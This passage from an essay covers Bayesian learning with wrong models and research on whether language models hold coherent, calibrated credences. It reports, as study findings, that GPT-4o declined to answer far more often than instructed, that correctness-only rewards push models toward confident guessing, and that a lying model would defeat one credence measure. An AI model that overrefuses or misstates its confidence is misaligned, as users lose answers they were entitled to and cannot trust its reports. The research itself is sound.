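With up to about 100 data points, the system's average squared error was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis in the space. The posterior favoured models with far too many variables, and the system's predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a sign that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they don't prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that permanent failure can happen in a more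 artificial classification problem.

The trouble comes from averaging over many bad regressions. They all agree near zero, so the average predicts the easy points very confidently and gains a lot of log-probability there. Elsewhere the regressions are wrong, but the average loses less log-probability there than it gains on the easy points. It therefore gives the data a higher probability than any single hypothesis does, while predicting the outcome badly. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that this is not a problem for someone who cares only about the log-probability of the data.

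Under the system's own probabilities, the average had less than a one in ten trillion chance of beating the hypothesis behind the data by such a margin, yet it did so within about 90 data points. A statistician who noticed this would suspect the model, but Bayes' rule has no step for acting on that suspicion.

### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

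posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(data | θ)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the system learns nothing. With η = 0.5, the odds in the coin example would be about 130,000 to 1 instead of 17 billion to 1.

Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each of several values. Before each new data point, it computes the posterior from the earlier ones. It then takes the log-probability each hypothesis gives the new point and averages these, weighted by the posterior. It picks the value of η with the highest total. Because hypotheses are scored individually, averaging the predictions of conflicting hypotheses doesn't raise the score. When the researchers chose η by the usual Bayesian criterion instead, it stayed close to 1 and the predictions didn't improve.

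SafeBayes did about as well as anyone could hope when half the data carry almost no information, and it was only slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example was "evilly chosen" and that they don't know how often real data cause the same problem. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) offers some evidence, since the learning rate selected by SafeBayes was below 1 for every real network tested.

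McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that once the posterior has concentrated, changing η hardly affects predictions. With η = 0.1, the coin system needs 10,000 tosses instead of 1,000 to reach odds of 17 billion to 1, and then it makes the same bad bets. Down-weighting helped in the regression because the posterior there was still spread over many bad hypotheses.

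A lower learning rate can also correct the width of an interval. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that more data generally gradually remove the influence of the prior but not the effects of a wrong model. Suppose the variance of the web service's failures is six times their mean, as it was over the ten days. A Poisson model's 95% interval for the average rate is then too narrow by a factor of √6, and contains the true average only about 58% of the time, however many days the system records. Setting η to 1/6 makes this interval the right width, though the model still underestimates how often very bad days occur. Jewson also points out that one learning rate generally can't correct every interval in a model with several parameters.

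Statisticians have proposed choosing the smallest η at which the model passes a posterior predictive check. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that this fails in ordinary linear regression with a very vague prior. If the noise variance is known, the p-value is the same for every η. If it is unknown, the p-value doesn't depend on the data, so the choice of η can be worked out before collecting any. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from choosing η on held-out data.

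### Weights that stay spread out

The two coin hypotheses could together have given excellent predictions, since the average of 0.4 and 0.8 is exactly 0.6. Bayes' rule moves away from that average as the data accumulate. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a replacement that moves towards it. They choose the weights Q over hypotheses that minimise

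−(1/n) Σ ln p_Q(x_i) + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n,

where p_Q is the prediction averaged over Q, and the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. The ordinary posterior minimises nearly the same expression, except that it scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores. For the coin, the new weights settle at one half each. If the true rate were 0.4, they would all move to 0.4.

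If the weights stay spread across several hypotheses however much data comes in, that is a sign that no single hypothesis is right. McLatchie and colleagues compare this to the dispute over how fast the universe is expanding. The standard cosmological model predicts a rate that measurements contradict, and more of the same measurements wouldn't make cosmologists more confident in the model's best-fitting parameters.

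Someone who wants credences has to give up a lot to use this method. There is no simple rule for updating the weights after a new observation, so the system has to recompute them from the whole dataset. The weights also can't be degrees of belief. A weight of one half on "the rate is 0.4" can't mean that the rate might well be 0.4, because 1,000 tosses have ruled that out. The method can't help if the true rate is 0.9 either, because no average of 0.4 and 0.8 can reach it. The weights are also hard to compute, although McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that makes this easier.

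### The agent and its statistician

Gelman and Shalizi describe the underlying difficulty as a principal-agent problem, a term from economics for when someone (the principal) depends on an agent whose interests differ and whom they can't fully monitor. Here, the principal is a scientist and the agent is the software the scientist uses, which has a prior over a fixed hypothesis space and learns only by Bayes' rule.

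Unlike the scientist, the agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. No data can make it less certain, because it gives everything outside its hypothesis space probability zero, and Bayes' rule can only multiply that zero. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, the agent's prior gives probability 1 to its posterior reaching the truth, even if none of its hypotheses is true. Shalizi's theorems don't help the agent either, because their conditions concern the real process as well as the prior, and he doubts that conditions on the prior alone could ever be enough. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the scientist has to check the agent's model by other means.

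When an AI system works on its own, it is less clear who checks its models. Gelman and Shalizi raised this question in their 2013 rejoinder. They thought a program could easily fit models and could perhaps expand them using a stock of parts, but they didn't see how it could judge whether simulated data looked like real data without a "homunculus", a little person inside to look at the graphs.

Language models can now do part of the work of criticizing models, as CriticAL did. But a critic with the same training as the model-builder may overlook the same things. Human critics could supervise a study of voting that takes months, but they are too slow for a monitoring system that decides how many engineers to wake at night. A separately trained critic seems better than either, as long as it overlooks different things than the model-builder does.

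Someone also has to decide in advance what the system should do after a failed check, because it can no longer rely on its posterior to choose an action. It might ask a person or fall back on a cautious default. Similarly, some robots rely less on their hypotheses about a person's goals when none of those hypotheses explains what the person does.

### Widening the prior

The standard Bayesian reply is that the coin system should have considered more hypotheses. The statistician Mark Schervish wrote in a 1995 textbook that people willing to entertain further models should add them to their set of hypotheses and update over the larger set. This works well for the coin, because if the system had spread even a trillionth of its prior evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, it would have become nearly certain that the rate was close to 0.6.

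The larger space still assumes that the tosses are independent, so its posterior couldn't show that the heads were clumped, as in Gelman's run of twenty outcomes. Gelman and Shalizi argue that every hypothesis space leaves something out, because however many models they consider, there are others they didn't think of and couldn't have dismissed. Even very flexible models assume things like independence, and a prior over everything compatible with what they know would be a "mess" they couldn't compute with or interpret. Bengio's prior over all computer programs would cover dependent tosses, but any real system can only approximate it, and the approximation may leave out the right program.

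Adding hypotheses can make things worse. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression recovered more slowly with 100 variables than with 50. The extra hypotheses were all about which variables matter, and none allowed the noise to vary.

Bayesian updating can still work when every hypothesis is false, if some hypotheses are close enough to the truth. Shalizi gives an example with sequences of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, each of which predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of previous ones. None is correct, since a block can be longer than any fixed memory, but chains with longer memories can come as close as you like. Under Shalizi's conditions, the posterior moves to chains with longer and longer memories, and being wrong does less and less harm.

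Gelman and Shalizi widen their own models all the time, but they object to relying on having widened them enough. The regression suggests that they are right, because the system needed information about which direction to widen its model in.

### None of the above

A system could instead reserve some of its prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis that all the others are false. To update the catch-all's probability, the system needs a probability for the data if the catch-all is true, and there is no obvious way to choose one.

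Suppose that the coin had landed heads only 450 times, which is still 3.2 standard deviations too many for a rate of 0.4. The system gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between 0.4 and 0.8. Its final credence in the catch-all depends heavily on what the catch-all predicts:

| What "none of the above" predicts | Credence in it after 450 heads |
|---|---|
| A fair coin | 2% |
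| Any rate from 0 to 1, all equally probable | 12% |
| Any rate from 0.4 to 0.5, all equally probable | 58% |

Each row is another explicit hypothesis, whereas a true catch-all would stand for ideas nobody has had, and nobody knows what those predict. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate the catch-all's likelihood, including it would change the posterior substantially. A Bayesian might welcome that change, since the catch-all is there to take over when every other hypothesis fails. But a system that has moved its credence to "none of the above" still has to predict the next toss, and it can't use the catch-all to do that.

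The catch-all could still serve as a signal for the system to stop relying on its other hypotheses. Used this way, it does the same job as a predictive check, and the likelihood the designer chooses for it acts as the threshold.

### Is the check secretly Bayesian?

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that people need checks to get beyond their first set of models, but he doubts that the checks fall outside Bayesian reasoning. Some cognitive scientists think human perception works by something like Bayesian inference over a huge library of possible patterns. If so, a statistician who looks at a graph and sees a curve has compared the fitted model with alternatives from that library without writing any of them down.

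He also thinks that formal p-values are a poor substitute for writing down the alternative model. He generated 50 data points from a curve with a few extreme outliers and fitted a straight line. The curve was easy to see, but a test statistic meant to detect it gave a p-value of 0.116, which wouldn't normally count against the line. When he added a curvature term to the model, the term's 95% interval ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well away from zero. He then searched for a statistic that would reject the correct model and found one with a p-value of 0.032.

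These examples are weaker objections than they seem. The first statistic used only four of the 50 points, so it had little power. The second came from searching for a failure without correcting for the search, a problem that CriticAL's adjustment for multiple tests addresses. Kruschke has a stronger argument when he says that we can learn more about what went wrong from a fitted alternative than from a p-value.

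In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi say Kruschke may be right that a system could judge misfit in a Bayesian way, and they would like to see someone automate it. But they disagree with his view that complex models deserve a penalty.

If Kruschke is right about perception, the statistician is a second Bayesian agent with a larger hypothesis space, which Kruschke calls the "mental prior". That space may not contain the truth either. An AI system built this way would catch only the mistakes that its inner model can't represent but its critic can. A predictive check is similarly limited to the statistics someone thinks of, though it is easier to think of a statistic than a full alternative model.

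### Sets of probabilities

All of these replies keep a single probability for each event. Another tradition lets a system hold a set of probability distributions when it can't justify choosing one. The statistician Peter Walley developed this approach at length in a 1991 book. A common rule is to judge each action by its worst expected result over the set and choose the action for which that result is best. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989.

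This accounts for the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The probability of red is 1/3, while the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on red has a better worst case than a bet on black. A bet on "black or yellow" likewise has a better worst case than a bet on "red or yellow", because its probability is 2/3 and that of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

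One way to build such a set is to start with one model and add those close to it. Jewson describes a classic version from robust statistics, in which a fraction ε of the data can come from any source and the rest come from the model. If the model's heads-rate is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, the overall heads-rate can be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.46. The set would include 0.6 only if ε were at least 1/3. Jewson adds that formal analyses of this kind are rare for the part of a model that describes the data. Gelman and Shalizi are sympathetic to a related practice in econometrics, where researchers report bounds on a quantity that their data can't determine exactly.

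Updating a set of distributions can make a probability less precise, whatever the system learns. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a coin of completely unknown bias, and reports only whether they landed the same way. Before the report, the probability that the fair coin shows heads is 1/2. If the system then updates every distribution in its set, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever report it gets. A system that judges by the worst case might pay not to hear the report, even though, by Good's theorem, free information never makes a Bayesian agent expect to do worse.

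Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning agents on such sets. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't hold a complete, correct hypothesis about it. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of distributions, which can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered coin toss lands heads and that the odd-numbered tosses could land either way. An agent that learned this could win every bet on an even-numbered toss and decline the other bets, without any model of the odd-numbered tosses.

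The agent takes the worst case within each set and averages these worst cases using its prior over the sets. When it updates, it keeps track of the reward its plan would have received had things gone differently, so that its later choices don't contradict its original plan. This avoids the problem with the two coins. For suitable collections of sets, the agent eventually does about as well as the best guarantee available from any set that contains the true process.

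The truth therefore only has to lie inside one of the hypotheses, rather than be one of them. If the only sets were "a rate from 0.3 to 0.5" and "a rate from 0.7 to 0.9", 600 heads in 1,000 would refute both, and the agent would again have only false hypotheses to choose from. Larger sets make this less likely but guarantee less. A set containing every rate from 0 to 1 can never fail a check on the number of heads, and an agent that held only that set would turn down every even-odds bet on the coin.

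## Whether language models have credences, and how coherent they are

The system that bet on coins kept a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, so its credences were explicit. Language models have no such list. They produce probabilities only for how a text continues, whereas a credence is about a proposition, something that can be true or false. For example, after the words "The web service will fail", a model might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.2. That is an estimate of how likely the writer was to put "tomorrow" next, rather than how likely the service is to fail tomorrow.

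Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains that behaviourists treat a credence as a summary of an agent's choices, in the spirit of Savage's theorem. On this view, an agent has a credence of 0.8 in rain if it acts as though the probability of rain were 0.8. Mentalists think a credence is a real internal state that helps to cause those choices. Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers usually mean the mentalist kind. Many of these researchers want to train models to report their confidence honestly, which makes sense only if the models have some confidence to report.

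Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, researchers can train a small network, called a probe, on a model's internal activity as it processes sentences, and the probe can then predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. The activity therefore carries information about truth. But a model could mark sentences as true or false without having any degree of belief in them.

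### From words to propositions

The obvious way to get a credence out of a model is to ask whether a statement is true and look at the probability it gives to "yes". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, refine this idea. A model can also agree by answering "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing with a proposition p, and call the total as(p). They do the same for all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p), and ignore everything else, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. The model's credence in p is then

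cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

A model that gives 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to changing the subject has a credence of 0.75.

Keeling and Street rejected the same formula, partly because some answers, such as "probably", express an attitude to the proposition without agreeing or disagreeing with it. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", both numbers seem to matter, but there is no obvious way to combine them.

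Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers such as "probably". They treat "probably" as the model's comment on its own confidence, and they want to check whether that comment fits the credence. They couldn't do so if the comment helped define the credence. That is a fair reply when hedged answers are rare. But if a model gives "probably" a probability of 95%, the formula calculates its credence from the plain yes and no answers, which together have at most 5%.

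Keeling and Street's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model can give "yes" a different probability when the same question is worded differently, as in "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The formula doesn't determine which wording gives the model's real credence.

Researchers also measure confidence by asking the model for a number, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a very low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time and looks certain of everything. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this by keeping the settings used in training, but they still see no account of why the frequency of an answer should track a credence.

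Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their formula captures only "revealed belief", so it would fail for a model that lies. They also doubt that every language model has beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text work as intended if they predict the text, whether or not it is true. That text contains many contradictions, so a model that predicts it well may well agree with both a claim and its negation.

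On this view, that changes when developers later train the model to answer truthfully. Its internal states then aim partly at truth, and the accuracy argument for coherence applies, because incoherent credences could always have been closer to the truth. But the model still carries what it learned from the contradictory text, so when a chatbot contradicts itself, it is hard to know whether it is failing to be coherent or accurately imitating its sources.

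### One number behind many answers

Behaviourists can avoid most of these problems by checking whether a credence predicts what a model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) described medical cases to language models. It asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one session and for a decision about the same patient in another.

If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill is the belief behind its decisions, it should treat patients as ill steadily more often as that probability rises. The probability should also reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of being ill and orders further tests for half of them. If the patients it picked turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the stated probability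 left out. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions did use such information, but not much of it in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't assume that any single answer is the belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with an unknown result. For each case they put 16 questions to the model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

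log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where α and β belong to the question and stay the same for every case. They estimated z from the answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable improvement. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate on kinds of question and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting.

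This is good evidence that the strongest models have something that works like a credence about each case. It doesn't show whether their credences are coherent, because all 16 questions concerned the same proposition. A model could have stable credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, which are incoherent because they should sum to 1.

### Declining to answer

Mentalists want to know whether anything inside the model causes such behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues looked for the cause of one simple decision, whether to answer a question at all. They tested four fairly old models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

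The models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen option, and used separate questions to rescale these probabilities so that they roughly matched the model's success rate. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and told the models to choose it whenever no answer was clearly correct.

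In the first round, GPT-4o couldn't decline any questions, and it got 63.7% right. In the second, it could decline. It declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, though only loosely for individual questions. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant material on Wikipedia. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to decline, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. Because GPT-4o couldn't decline in the first round, its confidence there can't have been a by-product of the decision to decline.

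To test for causation, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which that preference was slight, and computed the difference in average activity between the two groups. Gemma normally declined to answer 28.2% of 500 new questions. Adding a large multiple of the difference to its activity cut this to 7.0%, and subtracting the same multiple raised it to 66.5%. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

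The experiment shows that Gemma's internal activity controls whether it declines, but gives weaker evidence that confidence does. The researchers wanted to alter the signal Gemma uses to decide, so they built the difference from questions that offered the option to decline. The difference may therefore represent a preference for answering over declining, whether or not that preference comes from confidence. The 67% has a similar problem, because the probability Gemma gives to declining almost determines whether it declines. A difference taken from the first round, when Gemma couldn't decline, would have made a cleaner test.

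In a further round, the researchers told the models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When told to decline only if its confidence was below about 46%, it still declined half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own first-round answer and had it rate, in words, how likely the answer was to be right. The ratings were worse than the models' probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models, adding them to the probabilities improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, a probe could predict much of both measures from the activity just before the answer, and each measure contained information that the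 other lacked. The researchers conclude that both partly reflect a richer internal state. If so, the model may have a real state of confidence that no single number describes.

### A guaranteed profit against 15 models

It is easier to test whether a language model's stated probabilities are coherent than whether it has credences, because coherence depends only on the model's answers. By the Dutch book theorem, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from a set of stated probabilities exactly when they are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the size of that profit to measure incoherence.

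They gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day. The returns were in units of their recent standard deviation. In one especially incoherent case, the model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The two parts make up the whole, so their probabilities should sum to the whole's probability of 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the return falls in its range. A bettor can buy a ticket on each part for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a ticket on the whole for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays the dollar that the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way, or 1.113 cents per ticket.

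In general, let b_i be the number of tickets on event i, negative if the bettor sells them, and p_i the model's probability for it. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is

max over b of [ min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

The bettor picks the tickets that make the worst outcome as good as possible, with at most one ticket in total, counting fractions. A computer can solve this exactly. The bettor's gain in that worst outcome is also the smallest limit on changes to each stated probability that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of the two parts by 0.0111 each and lowering that of the whole by 0.0111 makes the parts add up to the whole.

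Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 such questions about each of 100 cases, with each question in a fresh session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 per ticket against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 per ticket. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

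The models' accuracy falls in a narrow range partly because daily stock returns are so hard to predict that knowledge hardly helps. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 questions. Coherence might not vary so much more than accuracy on questions where some models know a lot and others very little.

The researchers then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its answers less coherent, and the worst notes increased the profit about tenfold. One plausible reason is that the 70% raises the model's probabilities for both an event and its complement, so they sum to more than 1. Naming the company or quoting a news headline also made the answers less coherent, although a good forecaster would want both pieces of information.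 When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

Random variation can't explain much of this incoherence. When the questions were repeated five times, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer every time to 95% of them.

These errors are small for the better models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different formal standard and reaches a similar conclusion, that language models are rarely exactly coherent but can usually be made so with modest adjustments.

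### The law of total probability

The stock questions state how the events are related. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models for a harder kind of coherence, which requires the model to first infer something it hasn't been told. LawZero wants to train Scientist AI to have this kind of coherence, and Potash asked whether ordinary models already have it.

In one of his examples, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt includes each source's track record. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close and, in separate sessions, for the probabilities needed to work it out by another route. The correct values are 0.258 that a certain newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 that the plant will close if it is careless. By the law of total probability,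 the direct answer should be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model doesn't need to get these numbers right to be coherent. Its direct answer only has to match the one calculated from its other answers. Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. He also compared each direct answer with the true probability:

| Model | Average gap between the two routes | Average error of the direct answer |
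|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. When the prompt supplied all the numbers for a simple calculation, every model was almost perfectly coherent. This is weak evidence about their beliefs, because any model that calculates each answer correctly will be coherent. The gaps were larger when the prompt used words like "usually" and the claim had several parts. On those items, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model.

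Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, to separate lasting incoherence from sensitivity to wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them. A good part of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings, and averaging would not remove that part.

In every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was two to five times as large as when it was below 0.1, though the two most coherent models had only six gaps that large in total. Some relation of this kind is inevitable, because when two answers that ought to agree are far apart, at least one of them is wrong. Incoherence is still a useful warning sign, because anyone can compute the gap without knowing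 the truth.

The gap between the direct and calculated answers doesn't show which one to trust. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, but the calculated answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used nearly 17,000. When rewording a question made a model reason for longer, its answers became neither more nor less coherent.

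### Changing their minds

Credences should also change correctly when evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested this on models from five families, using the probabilities the models give to pieces of text. In the paper's example, the text is about literature, the writer's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the writer prefers reading "social observers".

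By Bayes' rule, this evidence should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by a ratio, the probability that a writer who has just named Austen would write "social observers" divided by the probability that one who has just named Shakespeare would. Imran and colleagues compared this ratio with the actual change in the odds, on a log scale, for 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and context in ten categories, including novelists. The correlation was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, the correlation rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.91).

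All the models changed their probabilities too little. On average, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 3, even in that Qwen model. Imran and colleagues don't know why.

This may reveal little about belief. The models were trained only to predict text, so Hofweber and colleagues would hesitate to say they have beliefs. Even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test, because people may write "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading social observers" more or less often than the same two sentences in reverse. The laws of probability allow this difference because the two orders are different texts.

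Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used a test that needs no outside evidence. A Bayesian can't expect to change its credence in a particular direction. If a doctor knows that tomorrow's test result will on average raise her credence in a diagnosis from 0.3 to 0.4, it should be 0.4 already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If θ_n is the model's set of probabilities over the possible answers after it has written n answers to the same question, then

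E[θ_(n+k) | the first n answers] = θ_n

for every later step k. Falck and colleagues had reported in 2024 that language models violate this property on artificial tasks, and concluded that the models aren't Bayesian in general.

Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answer ordinary multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with its earlier answers to the same question in view. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few answers it had given independently to the same question reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning it to make its early probabilities match its later ones. The researchers infer that the model has a coherent "true belief state" that it can't reach immediately.

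Their accuracy figures make it hard to accept that a long run of answers brings the model closer to what it really believes. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when they asked it directly, but only 50% when they judged it by a long run of its own answers. If the run had revealed its beliefs, those beliefs would have been much less accurate than its first responses. The instructions included a sample run with a mixture of letters, and the model may have been imitating it. When they first showed it five independent answers, its accuracy returned to 78%. Stable probabilities also aren't enough to show a stable belief, because the probabilities would stabilize too if the model were copying its earlier answers.

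### One set of beliefs, or none

This incoherence could have two explanations. A model might have a single coherent set of credences that its answers reflect imperfectly. Or it might have no such set and form a new judgement for each prompt, which need not be consistent with the others.

The strongest evidence for a single set of credences seems to be that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions at once. But a model that sees all the questions can choose probabilities for the four basic ranges of return and add them up to answer the rest. It could therefore have created a coherent set while answering, whether or not it had one before. One check would be to compare those four probabilities with the ones it gives in separate sessions.

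The effect of a phone battery on a stock forecast is easier to explain if the model forms a new judgement each time. Poor access to an existing belief could also explain it, but the more things distort a belief, the less the belief explains the answers. Similarly, if rewording only added noise to a coherent set of credences, averaging over wordings should bring all of Potash's gaps close to zero. It would do so for GLM but not for Gemini.

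Smolin and Wilder raise the further possibility that the beliefs belong to something smaller than the model, such as one conversation or a persona the model adopts. They had models reason about a case, then split the session into several copies and measured the belief in each. The beliefs changed considerably as the reasoning went on, so a conversation can develop a credence that the underlying model didn't start with. Beliefs specific to a conversation would also explain why GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent within one prompt but not across separate sessions.

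If credences belong to individual conversations, a Dutch book across several of them doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. One person can have a credence of 0.7 in rain and another a credence of 0.6 in no rain, and both can be coherent even though a bookmaker could profit by betting with both. But a company that runs one model in a million conversations would still bear the combined loss, since it would pay for all the bets.

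The results for GPT-6.1 Sol are hard to explain if it makes a fresh, unrelated judgement for every prompt. Potash collected all of its answers in separate sessions, yet its direct answers were on average only 0.08 from the values implied by its other answers, compared with 0.34 from the truth. Most of the error came from items that used words instead of numbers, where a model has to decide how often "usually" is. GPT-6.1 Sol evidently interpreted these words in much the same way every time, so its answers were wrong but consistent with each other. A system built on credences needs at least that much consistency, and small models like Claude Haiku 5.5 don't yet have it.

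## Making an assistant's stated confidence match how often it is right

GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities were much more consistent with each other than with the truth. Someone deciding whether to act on an assistant's answer needs its stated confidence to be calibrated as well as coherent. To work towards this, developers can train the model to report a better number, which then serves as a credence about its own answer. Or they can treat the model as a black box, compare its stated confidence with its results on held-out questions, and fit a correction.

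Researchers usually measure the gap between an assistant's stated confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into about ten bins by stated confidence, then find the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An assistant that states 90% confidence every time and is right half the time has a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

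### Why rewarding right answers alone produces guesses

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts questions with known answers, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a confident wrong answer scores the same as a tentative one.

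The tests that companies use to compare models create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit was minimal.

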